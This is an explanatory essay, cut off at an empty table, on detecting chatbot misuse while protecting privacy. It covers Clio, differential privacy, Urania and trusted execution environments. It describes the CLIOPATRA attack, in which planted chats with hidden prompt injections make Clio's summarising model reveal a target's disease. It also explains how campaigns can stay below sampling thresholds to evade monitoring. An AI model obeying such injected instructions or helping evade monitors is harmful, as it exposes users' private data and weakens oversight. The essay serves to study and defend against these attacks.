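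Companies choose their minimums by judgment. PPC Land reports that Google's Ads Data Hub, which gives advertisers statistics about their audiences, drops results that describe fewer than about 50 users. Customers of Amazon's AWS Clean Rooms can choose any minimum from 2 to 100,000. OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT includes only results that cover at least 100 users, according to Annamalai and colleagues.

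### Counting accounts or conversations

Sweeney's definition assumes that each row belongs to a different person, which isn't true of conversations. Someone with a rare illness might have 200 conversations about it. If a provider required only 50 conversations, it could publish a cluster that describes a single patient. Clio therefore sets minimums for both accounts and conversations. The table shows invented cases with both minimums set at 50.

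| Group | Accounts | Conversations | Enough conversations? | Enough accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient asking about a rare illness | 1 | 200 | Yes | No |
| An attacker sending versions of a jailbreak | 1 | 300 | Yes | No |
| Students preparing for the same exam | 60 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| A spammer with many accounts | 80 | 4,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Daniel asking about the guards | 1 | 1 | No | No |

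The account minimum protects the patient but also hides the attacker, because no one can tell them apart from the counts alone. If a provider counted only conversations, its analysts would see both.

The minimum also applies to accounts rather than people, so a family that shares a login counts as one user, while the spammer counts as 80. This helps a safety team, because the spam network is large enough to appear on the dashboard. But someone willing to open enough accounts can also bring another user's group up to the minimum size, so that it is no longer hidden.

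### How a rare case disappears

Suppose an analyst runs Clio on a random 0.1% of a day's 500 million conversations, and Clio shows only clusters with at least 20 conversations. Five of that day's conversations come from someone planning an attack.

Most likely, none of the five is in the sample. The chance that it includes at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

or about one in 200. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the provider would have to sample about 45% of all conversations. For a 95% chance of including all five, it would have to sample 99%.

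The sampling method also affects which conversations a provider finds. For some of their studies, Tamkin and colleagues picked conversations at random, so a long conversation was as likely to be included as a short one. For others, they picked Claude's answers at random and included the conversations containing them. If a provider samples 0.1% of answers, a conversation with 100 answers has about a 10% chance of being included, while a conversation with one answer has a 0.1% chance. Sampling answers helps to find people who work with the model for hours, but not someone who asks a single alarming question.

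When a sample contains no dangerous conversations, the provider learns less than it might hope. The highest rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence, after *n* sampled conversations without a dangerous one, is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a sample of a million conversations contains no dangerous ones, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 per million. In the example, that would be 1,500 a day, which is 300 times the actual number. To rule out as few as five a day, the provider would have to find none in a sample of 45% of the day's conversations, or about 225 million. These figures assume that the software recognizes every dangerous conversation it reads. If it recognizes only half of them, the upper limit from the million-conversation sample doubles to about 6 per million. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that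 Clio cannot prove that a behavior is absent.

If the sample does include one of the five conversations, Clio may put it in a small cluster of its own and then drop the cluster. PPC Land notes that small groups disappear from advertising reports without an error message. If Clio also gave no warning, an analyst couldn't tell whether it had dropped a cluster or there had been nothing to find.

More often, the conversation probably ends up in a large harmless cluster. Clio uses k-means, which tries to reduce the total squared distance between the embeddings and the centers of their clusters. If all embeddings have length one, giving the dangerous conversation its own cluster reduces this total by at most 4. Splitting a cluster of 1,000 conversations with an average squared distance of 0.5 reduces it by 50, even if the split lowers the average by only a tenth. The algorithm therefore tends to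 use its limited number of clusters to divide common topics more finely. The question about guards might join hundreds of questions about shift work. Tamkin and colleagues list poor grouping of rare topics among Clio's limitations.

Sampling can hide campaigns as well. A campaign of 10,000 conversations would have about ten in the 0.1% sample. If Clio put all the sampled conversations in one cluster, the chance of reaching the minimum of 20 would be about 0.35%. The chance would be 53% for a campaign of 20,000 conversations and 98% for one of 30,000. Someone who knew the sampling rate and the minimum could keep a campaign small enough to escape notice.

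A provider can raise the chance of sampling a dangerous conversation by having a model screen conversations by subject first, as Anthropic did before the 2024 US elections. Suppose a similar screen for violence keeps 1% of the day's traffic, including all five dangerous conversations. A sample of 500,000 then covers a tenth of what remains, and the chance of including at least one of the five rises from 0.5% to 41%. But a model must then read all 500 million conversations, as the first classifier did in the staged system. If a model is already reading every conversation, the provider would do better to send the most alarming ones directly to a stronger model than to sample them for clustering.

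### The abuse that clustering found

Clio has worked well against misuse that leaves many similar conversations. Besides the search-engine spam network, Tamkin and colleagues describe a large cluster in which many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic removed the accounts because they were coordinated. It generally doesn't ban people for a single sexually explicit request. In a third case, heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude.

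Clio has an advantage over simpler tools because it compares meanings instead of exact words. Several of these operations used formats that a search for repeated text would have missed, but their summaries were similar enough for Clio to group them.

These cases are good evidence that clustering can reveal coordinated abuse, but they all involved a lot of traffic and none was an attempt to cause mass harm. A group making a weapon would have much less reason to send thousands of similar requests. Clustering is more promising for detecting cyberattacks, because an attacker may run the same operation against many victims.

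### One tool, two sets of privacy rules

Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes "a different version of Clio" for safety investigations. This version keeps small clusters, skips the final privacy check and lets authorized staff trace results to individual accounts. It also covers some API traffic but excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organizations with zero data retention.

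Keeping small clusters only partly solves the problem of rare cases. A dangerous conversation may still be missing from the sample or be grouped into a large cluster with a harmless title. Clio therefore remains a poor tool for finding a single example of extreme misuse. The main benefit of the safety settings is that they let staff trace a suspicious cluster to the people behind it.

Clio is therefore "privacy-preserving" only when it is run for research, where the minimum group size and the final check limit what even a curious analyst can learn about someone. In safety work, users depend on Anthropic to choose authorized staff carefully and to prevent them from looking people up without a good reason. Anthropic could loosen those access rules without outside researchers noticing.

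According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company's standard practice is to pass aggregated results to its Safeguards team when a research run reveals violations of its rules. These results don't identify anyone, but the team could look into the same topic with a version of Clio that does. This is a reasonable way to follow up on serious misuse, but it means that a user's conversation can contribute to an anonymous study and then help start an investigation that identifies users.

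### Padding a cluster with planted chats

A minimum size assumes that the other people in a group are real. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai and colleagues test what happens when an attacker supplies them. They imagine an attacker who knows someone's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease the person mentioned to a chatbot. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker writes chats about a person of the same age and gender with the same symptom, so that Clio is likely to group them with the target's chat.
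2. The chats also contain hidden instructions meant to make the model that describes the cluster include the disease. Slipping instructions into text that a model will process is called prompt injection.
3. The attacker plants one chat fewer than the cluster needs, for example 49 if the minimum is 50.
4. If the target's chat joins them, the cluster is large enough for Clio to publish. If not, Clio drops it.

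The threshold helps the attacker, because the appearance of the cluster is a sign that the target is in it. If the system also counts accounts, the attacker would need to spread the chats over many accounts.

The researchers mixed 100 invented medical chats, which were the attack's targets, with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. They then ran their local copy of Clio on the mixture with each family of models. In the most cautious version of the attack, the attacker named a disease only if the expected cluster appeared.

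| Models running Clio | Targets for which the attacker named a disease | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The widely quoted figure of 65% comes from the Qwen models, but Anthropic runs Clio on Claude and wrote the prompts for that model. The result for Claude is still troubling. A model that guessed from age, gender and symptom alone was right for 22% of the targets, but there was no way to tell which guesses were right. Someone using the attack would learn fewer diseases than by guessing, but could be nearly certain of each one.

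Across the four families, Clio's final privacy check flagged none of the 163 clusters from which the attacker extracted a disease using five known symptoms. It gave more than half of them the best possible privacy rating, often because the descriptions contained no names or places and the symptoms seemed generic. The same kind of check had scored 98% in Anthropic's own test, but the failing examples in that test contained invented private details such as names and addresses. A check for obvious identifiers can miss a description that is revealing only to someone who already knows the target's age and symptoms.

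Human reviewers might not notice the attack either. In another version, the attacker disguised the cluster as one about an ordinary research paper with the disease in its title. With Claude models, the attacker recovered the disease for 25% of the targets this way, compared with 26% in the obvious version, again with no wrong answers. About 15% of the disguised descriptions still contained an age, gender or symptom.

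The researchers also tried to steal access keys from invented requests for computer code and succeeded in 56 of 100 cases. This experiment was more artificial because the invented users had asked the model to reproduce the keys exactly.

Scale is the strongest reason to doubt that the attack would work on a real system. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker recovered the disease for 26% of targets in a collection of 1,000 conversations, 8% in 10,000 and 2% in 100,000. In a larger collection, the planted chats are less likely to end up in the same cluster as the target's.

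Random sampling makes the attack harder. If a study uses 0.1% of conversations, the attacker has to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's chat has a one in 1,000 chance of being included. Combined with the 2% success rate, the attack has about a one in 50,000 chance of working against a person who mentioned the disease in one conversation. It would be more likely to work against someone who discusses the disease every day, or in a study that samples a large share of a small group of users.

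Any single conversation has a 99.9% chance of being left out of the sample. That protects this person from an attacker, but it also means the provider will probably miss someone who plans violence in a single conversation.

In *Research highlight*, a post on the blog Ted is writing things, the privacy engineer Damien Desfontaines points out that specialists have known for decades that k-anonymity is vulnerable to attackers who can add records. He criticizes Anthropic for presenting Clio's design as private in itself without considering this danger. But he thinks Clio may be safe enough in practice, partly because of the sampling and partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly.

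### Sharing the clusters with outsiders

That second reason became weaker in August 2026, when Anthropic published cluster descriptions and counts from three outside studies by researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In this pilot program, each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 consumer conversations from April and May. The researchers received only the cluster descriptions and counts, not the conversations. The Stanford group, for example, found that more than half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential work to Claude.

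Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing it, and they removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. They let the researchers see most descriptions of misuse but held back those that explained how people had got around Claude's safeguards.

The privacy researchers at Imperial College London audited these clusters with $1,000 in credits for using Claude and a document listing the attacks that Anthropic wanted to guard against. The attacks included naming individuals, learning something sensitive about a small group such as a local congregation, and learning about a company's secret plans. The team found no such violations. It did recognize an open-source tool, but this didn't reveal who had used the tool.

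This is encouraging evidence about the risk from someone who only reads the published results. But the audit didn't test an attack like the one in *CLIOPATRA*, because the Imperial team received the finished clusters and so couldn't plant conversations in April or May.

Anthropic considers such an attack impractical. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant the chats or what the researchers were asking. The chats would also have to be picked in random sampling, form a tight enough cluster, and pass automated and human review.

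The arguments about timing and sampling are strong. An attacker could plant chats continuously, but this would be expensive and might draw attention. The argument about review is much weaker, since the automated check missed all 163 clusters and the disguised descriptions were designed to get past people. Anthropic could test the whole defense by letting outside researchers plant chats around invented patients before a real study, without telling the staff who review the clusters.

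Published totals can reveal groups that Anthropic has hidden. If a cluster has 100 conversations, and Anthropic reports that 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium, the one remaining conversation must have shown high frustration. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless it reveals something sensitive about an identifiable person, group or organization. Anthropic also merges some groups that are too small to publish separately, so an unusual activity may remain in the published data under a title that mostly describes something else.

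After the audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. If the minimum went from 50 to 500, an attacker would need ten times as many accounts to pad a cluster. Researchers would also no longer see a group of 200 people who shared an uncommon problem, such as a side effect of a new drug. The change would not affect whether someone like Daniel is detected, because even a minimum of two accounts would hide him.

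## Differential privacy and the limit on detecting one person

Annamalai and colleagues got around Clio's minimum cluster size by planting chats. Differential privacy (DP) doesn't have this weakness. It mathematically guarantees that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any output, no matter who wrote the other records. Software usually achieves this by adding random noise to its results. But the same guarantee means the output can't reliably reveal a single dangerous record.

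### The definition and what it rules out

Let *M* be a program that analyzes a log of conversations, and let *D* and *D′* be two logs that are identical except that one contains a conversation the other lacks. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outputs *S*,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely one record can make any output. An ε of 0.1 allows an increase of about 11%, an ε of 1 allows a factor of 2.7, and an ε of 10 allows a factor of 22,000. Delta (δ) allows for rare failures of this limit, and it must be tiny because those failures can be severe. For example, a program that published each conversation in full with a probability of one in a million would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Run on a daily log of 500 million conversations, it would still expose those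 of about 500 people each day.

Now suppose the output is an alert about Daniel's account. One log contains his conversation about the guards and the other doesn't. Let *d* be the chance of an alert with the conversation (the detection rate) and *f* the chance without it (the false-positive rate). An alert is an output like any other, so

$$d \le e^{\varepsilon} f + \delta$$

With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, this gives

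$$d \le 2.718 \times 0.0001 + 0.000001 \approx 0.00027$$

or about 1 in 3,700. The limit is the same however good the classifier is, and it would still apply if Daniel had typed out a full plan and a date. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot each day and ten of them have a dangerous conversation. At this limit, the provider would flag about 10,000 harmless accounts a day and about one dangerous account a year.

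Accepting more false positives doesn't make the alert practical. Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019), in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, consider a yes-or-no question whose correct answer depends on one record. They prove that any program with δ = 0 has an error rate of at least 1/(1 + *e*<sup>ε</sup>) either when the record is present or when it is absent. For ε = 1, that is 27%, so a provider that wanted to catch 73% of dangerous users would have to flag 27% of everyone else.

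A larger ε would allow better detection, but only by giving up privacy. Ignoring δ, the definition caps the ratio of an alert's detection rate to its false-positive rate at *e*<sup>ε</sup>. The first-stage classifier in the running example has a ratio of 990, which would require an ε of at least 6.9. Matching the two stages combined would require an ε of about 13.8, which lets one conversation make an output almost a million times more likely.

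Repeated analyses of the same data weaken the privacy guarantee because their epsilons add up. If an alert with an ε of 1 runs on a 30-day log every day, it uses each conversation 30 times, and the simplest guarantee for the whole month has an ε of 30.

### Why a campaign can still show up

The limit loosens quickly when several records point the same way. Start with a log that contains none of an attacker's conversations and add them one at a time. Each addition can multiply the chance of an alert by *e*<sup>ε</sup> and add δ, so after two the limit is *e*<sup>ε</sup>(*e*<sup>ε</sup>*f* + δ) + δ. After *k* it is

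$$d_k \le e^{k\varepsilon} f + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

This property is called group privacy. With the same numbers as before, the limit rises to about 1.5% for five conversations. For ten, the right-hand side is more than 2, so the limit has no effect, because no probability can exceed 1.

A simple alarm comes close to these limits. Suppose software counts the conversations that match some description and adds random noise with scale 1/ε, drawn from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero). It raises the alarm if the result exceeds about 8.5. If no conversations match, the alarm goes off once in 10,000 times.

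| Matching conversations | Highest detection rate under the formula | Detection rate of the noisy count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027% | 0.027% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | No limit | 89% |
| 15 | No limit | 99.9% |

The noise would hardly affect a search for large campaigns. A classifier that wrongly matches 0.1% of 500 million conversations produces a count of about 500,000 on an ordinary day, and chance alone would move that count by about 700 from one day to the next. Noise of about 1 adds almost nothing to that variation. With or without it, a campaign of 10,000 conversations would stand out and a campaign of ten would not. But the noisy count shows only that something unusual is happening, and somebody has to go back to the log to find out who is behind it.

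The guarantee in these calculations covers one conversation at a time. A patient who has 200 conversations about a rare illness gets almost no protection from it, because together those conversations can change the output as much as a campaign does. To protect whole users, the software has to cap how much each user can add to the results and scale the noise to that cap. Like Clio's account minimum, this also shields an attacker who sends 300 versions of a jailbreak from one account. With a cap of one conversation per user, the alarm has a 1 in 3,700 chance of catching that attacker.

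### Urania, a version of Clio with a guarantee

Clio has no formal guarantee of this kind. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, describe a system from Google Research that produces similar descriptions under differential privacy:

1. A model summarizes each conversation in up to 20 words, and software turns the summary into an embedding.
2. A differentially private version of k-means chooses the cluster centers, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
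3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those below a cutoff. It samples conversations from the rest, and a model picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common.
4. A model writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords alone.

The model in the last step never receives a conversation, so it can't repeat an unusual phrase from a chat or follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in one. The noise occasionally pushes an empty cluster over the cutoff, and the system then assigns it random keywords and describes conversations that never took place.

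Suppose one user asks how to make a nerve agent. The private clustering can't move a center noticeably toward that conversation, so the conversation probably ends up in a cluster of chemistry homework. If it did get its own cluster, the cutoff would almost certainly remove that cluster. In the homework cluster, the system may not sample the conversation, and if it does, "nerve agent" gets one vote against hundreds for "chemistry".

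A keyword can be voted on only if it is on the list, and it may not be. In one version, a model suggests three to five keywords for each conversation, and the system keeps only those that enough conversations share. By the paper's formula, if this step has an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, a keyword must be suggested for about 66 conversations to have a roughly even chance of being kept. This step leaves several thousand keywords, which a model then cuts to about 200, under instructions to prioritize common, diverse and representative words if necessary.

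This last cut can hide large groups as well. Ten thousand conversations about nerve agents might form a big cluster and still be labeled "Chemistry and Education". In one real conversation from the paper, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, and Urania labeled its cluster "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suggest that the list may have lacked words like "Russian". A safety team could fix this part of the problem by adding its own terms, which wouldn't reduce users' privacy because the terms wouldn't come from their conversations.

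Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared its descriptions with those from a simplified copy of Clio. The totals below include an ε of 1 each for the cluster sizes and the keyword list.

| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Total ε | Share of the copy's topics that Urania kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | No guarantee | 90.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72.3% |
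| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 7.8% |

At a total epsilon of 17, one conversation could in theory make an output 24 million times more likely, so the setting that kept most of the topics provides very little privacy protection. At 5, the factor is still large, at about 150, and more than nine-tenths of the topics were lost. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to their clustering algorithm, so a better one might keep more topics.

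Models that compared the two sets of descriptions chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because a model that scored the descriptions separately gave both sets an average below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that models choose the broad titles because they seem comprehensive, and that people would notice the missing detail.

The privacy test is even weaker. The researchers ran both systems on 100 invented conversations. In half of the 200 runs, one of the conversations was a sensitive one about health, and the researchers tried to tell from the descriptions whether it had been included. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the copy of Clio. With so few runs, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. They also used an ε of 21 and did not seriously attempt an attack.

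The stronger evidence for Urania's privacy is its proof, which covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Annamalai and colleagues contrast this formal guarantee with Clio's layered heuristics, and they doubt that the fixes Anthropic is exploring will be enough without such a guarantee. But Urania's proof covers only single conversations, and Liu and colleagues leave protecting a user's whole set of conversations as an open problem.

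### Google's provably private insights

Urania was a research project, but Google already uses a simpler system in a product. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how the company learns what people do with Recorder, a transcription app on its Pixel phones. If a user has turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone", the phone encrypts some transcripts and uploads them with a list of allowed processing steps. A server decrypts them only inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that processes data without letting the machine's operator read it. There, a small model from Google's Gemma family sorts each transcript into a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting. The system releases only the total number of transcripts in each category, with noise added.

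Google's developers can change the question they ask the model as often as they like, because the noise protects users whatever the question is. Lagzdin and Ramage point out that even a question designed to single out one user would reveal nothing about that person. The noise protects users from prying developers, but it equally prevents a safety investigator from finding out whether anyone has mentioned the guards at a certain depot.

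The post gives the guarantee as an ε of 1 for each user. But in the technical paper on the system, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain that the guarantee currently applies to each upload from a device. An ε of 1 therefore holds for each user only if all their data for the period arrives in a single upload. If a phone uploaded every day for a week, the guarantee for its owner would weaken to an ε of 7. Cheu and colleagues planned to let the server regroup uploads by user and week.

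Their paper also shows that one small step without noise can easily undo the privacy protection of the others. The system limits how many categories one upload may count toward, and it bases this limit on the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per upload. Suppose an attacker knows that Alice's upload belongs either to "normal" alone or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". The attacker mixes it with 82 fake uploads that belong to one category and 17 that belong to two. In the sorted list of 100, the 83rd value then equals Alice's, so an exact percentile would reveal whether her upload belongs to "embarrassing". Google's system therefore adds noise to this step too.

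Outsiders can check much of this, because Google publishes the code and phones upload data only if a public log lists the software that will handle it. Each upload also carries permissions that fix ε and δ and limit how many times the server may use the data. The hardware remains a weak point, since an operator might learn something from the timing of the computation or the length of the encrypted data.

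The system is also small. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that production runs handle up to about 100,000 inputs at a time with a 4-billion-parameter model. A chatbot with 500 million conversations a day would need 5,000 such runs daily. Tandon's slides show three example output categories, "Reminder", "Business Meeting" and "Alien encounter", each of which can be released or withheld. The system withholds a category if it is rare enough, so the analyst never learns that it exists.

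*Toward provably private learning from federated data*, which Google Research announced in October 2026, extends the approach to training models on users' data, with guarantees that outsiders can verify. A provider could train a misuse classifier in a similar way, so that the classifier revealed almost nothing about any one user's conversations. But the classifier would also learn almost nothing from an attack method that only one user had tried.

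### The guarantee covers only what comes out

The guarantee of differential privacy applies only to the outputs that the private program releases, so a provider using it can still detect a dangerous user, and its users can't be sure that nobody will identify them. Liu and colleagues state that Urania's guarantee covers the final descriptions and does not address the risks of collecting everyone's conversations in one place. A provider could publish Urania's descriptions every week, keep the full log, run an ordinary classifier on each message and send Daniel's conversation to a reviewer the same evening. The published descriptions would still be differentially private, although the alert would not.

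The two can work well together, as they do in Google's SafetyCore, an Android service whose classifiers run on the phone and warn people about unwanted content. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a system that lets its developers measure how often such warnings are right without seeing the content behind any of them. Each phone encrypts its report so that the server can decrypt only a noisy total. The warning needs no noise because it goes only to the phone's owner.

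A chatbot provider could measure its safeguards in a similar way by publishing a noisy count of the flags reviewers dismissed each month. With thousands of dismissals, the noise would barely matter. But unlike SafetyCore's warnings, an alert to the provider's staff informs someone other than the user. A privacy policy that mentions the technique should therefore specify which outputs differential privacy covers and whether a separate system can pass conversations to people.

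### Protecting everyone except the targets

Some researchers have tried to give alerts a privacy guarantee that covers everyone except the targets. Each proposal needs a way to decide who is a target.

*Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) describes how an agency might search a network of contacts for targets, with terrorism and epidemics as the motivating cases. The agency can see who is in contact with whom and starts from one known target. Everyone is either targeted or protected, and the agency can find out which by investigating a person, but it can investigate only a limited number of people. It first investigates the contacts of each target it finds. When it runs out of contacts, it ranks everyone else by closeness to the known targets, adds noise to the ranking, and investigates people in that order until it finds a new group of targets. Someone who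 sees the final list of targets is guaranteed to learn little about any protected person's contacts. The privacy loss grows with the number of separate groups found, regardless of how many people the agency investigates.

The researchers tested this on a network of 235,710 film actors, some of whom they had artificially marked as targets. When most targets belonged to one large group, the private search found nearly as many as an ordinary search. When the targets were spread over several medium-sized groups, it found fewer than the ordinary search. When all the groups were small, both searches found few targets, which suggests that neither would be good at finding people who act alone.

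Kearns and colleagues point out that an agency that investigated everyone would satisfy their definition perfectly, with ε = 0, because it would never need to use anyone's contacts. The definition limits what the list of targets reveals to others, and only the budget limits how many innocent people the agency investigates. For a chatbot provider, an investigation means reading someone's conversations, so the definition would permit the intrusion that users fear. It also assumes that whether someone is a target is a fixed fact, separate from the private data, and that an investigation reliably uncovers it. That may be true of an infection, but Daniel may not have decided what he is going to do, and the main evidence about him is the private conversation itself.

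Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues (2017), in *One-sided Differential Privacy*, use a rule that labels each record sensitive or non-sensitive, and they protect only the sensitive ones. A provider could label harmless conversations sensitive and planned attacks non-sensitive. The inequality then has to hold in only one direction, when a harmless conversation is replaced by something else. It no longer stops an alert from being far likelier for an attack than for a harmless conversation. It does still limit how much likelier silence can be for the harmless one. If δ = 0,

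$$1 - f \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-d), \quad \text{so} \quad d \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1-f)$$

With almost no false positives, the detection rate can reach 63% at ε = 1 and 95% at ε = 3, far higher than 1 in 3,700.

The remaining limit prevents what Doudalis and colleagues call an exclusion attack. Suppose a building's tracking system reports Bob's location unless he is in the smokers' lounge. If it reports nothing, you know he is in the lounge. The system therefore has to withhold some harmless locations too. For a provider, this would mean deliberately ignoring 37% of planned attacks at ε = 1 so that its inaction didn't prove a conversation harmless. Few users would object to being proved harmless, so ignoring those attacks would bring very little benefit.

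A more serious objection is that the rule must already distinguish dangerous conversations from harmless ones. If the provider used the cheap classifier as its rule, about 500,000 harmless conversations a day would lose their protection, many of them from novelists and security researchers. The proof against exclusion attacks also assumes that an attacker knows of no connections between records, but conversations by the same user are connected. *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy* (2021) examines this weakness.

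Definitions made for anomaly detection are meant to avoid such a rule by treating the unusual records as the targets. *Using Noisy Binary Search for Differentially Private Anomaly Detection* (Bittner, Sarwate and Wright, 2018) adapts group testing, which the US military considered during the Second World War as a way to screen draftees for syphilis with fewer blood tests. The software splits people into two groups, measures the highest suspicion score in each with noise added, gives more weight to the group that seems more likely to contain the anomaly, and then splits them again. Without noise, finding one conversation among 500 million would take about 29 rounds. Adding noise increases the number of rounds, and each round adds to the total ε.

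Bittner and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which the software assumes there is exactly one anomaly, the assumption is correct, and the anomaly's score is clearly higher than everyone else's. A provider doesn't know how many dangerous users there are on a given day, and a thriller writer may well score higher than any of them. If there were no dangerous user, the software would still spread a total probability of one among innocent people, because its probabilities always add up to one.

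Asif and colleagues drop the assumption of a single anomaly. They call a record anomalous if no more than a set number of records are similar to it. The full guarantee covers normal records and those that would become normal if a few others were added or removed. The rest get less protection the more unusual they are. This definition, called *sensitive privacy*, allows much more accurate detection of extreme outliers. *DPOAD* (2022) argues that both this definition and the one from Bittner and colleagues suit only limited cases, and instead guarantees protection for a chosen percentage of the data. Even at 99.9%, a service with 100 million users, each with one record, could leave 100,000 of them without the guarantee.

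Being unusual isn't illegal, and in a chatbot's logs it is a poor sign of danger. Asif and colleagues nevertheless defend weaker protection for anomalies, partly by arguing that European privacy law lets people lose some privacy over illegal activity. Under their approach, the only user who asks about a rare disease would lose protection, while an attacker who sent 300 versions of the same jailbreak would keep it because each version would have 299 others close by.

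## Automated checks that report an alert but not the content

Differential privacy makes an alert about one person unreliable. A provider can instead keep the alert accurate and limit what it reveals. Software reads every conversation in full and reports to people only that it has found one of a defined set of dangers. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both built such systems for business customers who did not want a provider to store their conversations for 30 days.

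### Five design choices

Suppose a hospital group's IT department uses an AI model to maintain its network, and a thief steals the group's API key. Over a week, the thief asks the model how to find backup servers, how to export a list of administrators and how to pause a security alarm. Each request could have come from the IT department. Designing a check that connects the requests involves five choices.

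The conversations must be stored somewhere for the week. If the hospital group stores them in its own cloud account, the provider can truthfully claim zero data retention, but a copy still exists. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out that no system can detect behavior over time without retaining some information.

Somebody also has to hold the encryption key. If the hospital group holds it, the group can let the checking software use the key and withdraw that permission later. The software could then no longer check the content, so the provider needs a way to notice the withdrawal and stop serving the account.

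The check needs readable text, so some computer has to decrypt the conversations. That computer could belong to the provider, a cloud company or the hospital group. A customer that ran the check on its own machines could tamper with it, or study it to learn what it misses.

The alert can be as short as "cyberattack, high severity" or as long as a summary of the week. A shorter alert reveals less about the user but gives the recipient less to act on.

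Finally, someone has to receive the alert. The hospital group can quickly find out that nobody in its IT department was working at 3 a.m. The provider can't, but it may notice that nine other customers had similar alerts that week.

### Trusted execution environments

If the check runs on the provider's computers, the customer has to trust that nobody there copies the decrypted text. A trusted execution environment, like the one in which Google decrypts Recorder transcripts, reduces the need for trust. Remote attestation lets someone far away confirm which program is running inside it. A check could combine them like this:

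1. The processor sets aside part of the computer's memory and encrypts everything in it with a key that never leaves the chip. An administrator who inspects that memory finds only scrambled data.
2. As the checking program loads, the processor computes a hash of it, called a measurement. Changing a single character of the program would change the measurement.
3. The customer's key server sends a random number, so that nobody can replay an old reply.
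4. The program creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. The processor then signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and the public key of that pair.
5. The key server checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the version that the customer has approved.
6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the data key with that public key and sends it. Only the program inside the protected memory can open it.
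7. The program decrypts the conversations, examines them and releases the alert.

In symbols, the report is

$$R = \text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(H(\text{program}),\ n,\ pk\big)$$

where *H* is the hash function, *n* the random number and *pk* the program's public key. Without *pk* in the report, a dishonest operator could forward a genuine report from an honest program and substitute a public key of their own.

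Attestation proves which program is running, but not that it is safe. An approved program could still leak text through its alerts. If an alert can take 100 values (say, 20 categories at five levels of severity), it carries at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A program designed to leak text could therefore send about 830 characters in 1,000 alerts. Customers can limit this by capping the number of alerts and checking them against their own logs.

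The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. It recovered the secret keys that sign attestation reports on recent Intel machines, which would let an attacker forge the report in step 4. The attack requires physical access to the server, but the company that runs the data center has that access, and the hardware is supposed to keep that company out.

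Updates are also a problem, because a provider may want to change its detection software within hours of discovering a new jailbreak, and each change alters the measurement. The update arrives late if customers review every version, but if their key servers accept anything the provider signs, they learn very little from attestation. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the outline of a talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges of these designs.

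OpenAI's August preview and Anthropic's September announcement both promise that staff don't need to see the content, but neither mentions a trusted execution environment. Encryption under a customer's key protects stored data from the provider's staff, but does not by itself protect the text while software examines it.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems

OpenAI calls its system Private Safety Processing (PSP), and Anthropic calls its system Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that the companies had reached "the same solution", according to The Stack. But in the published descriptions, OpenAI receives an alert and Anthropic might not.

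| | OpenAI's PSP | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|
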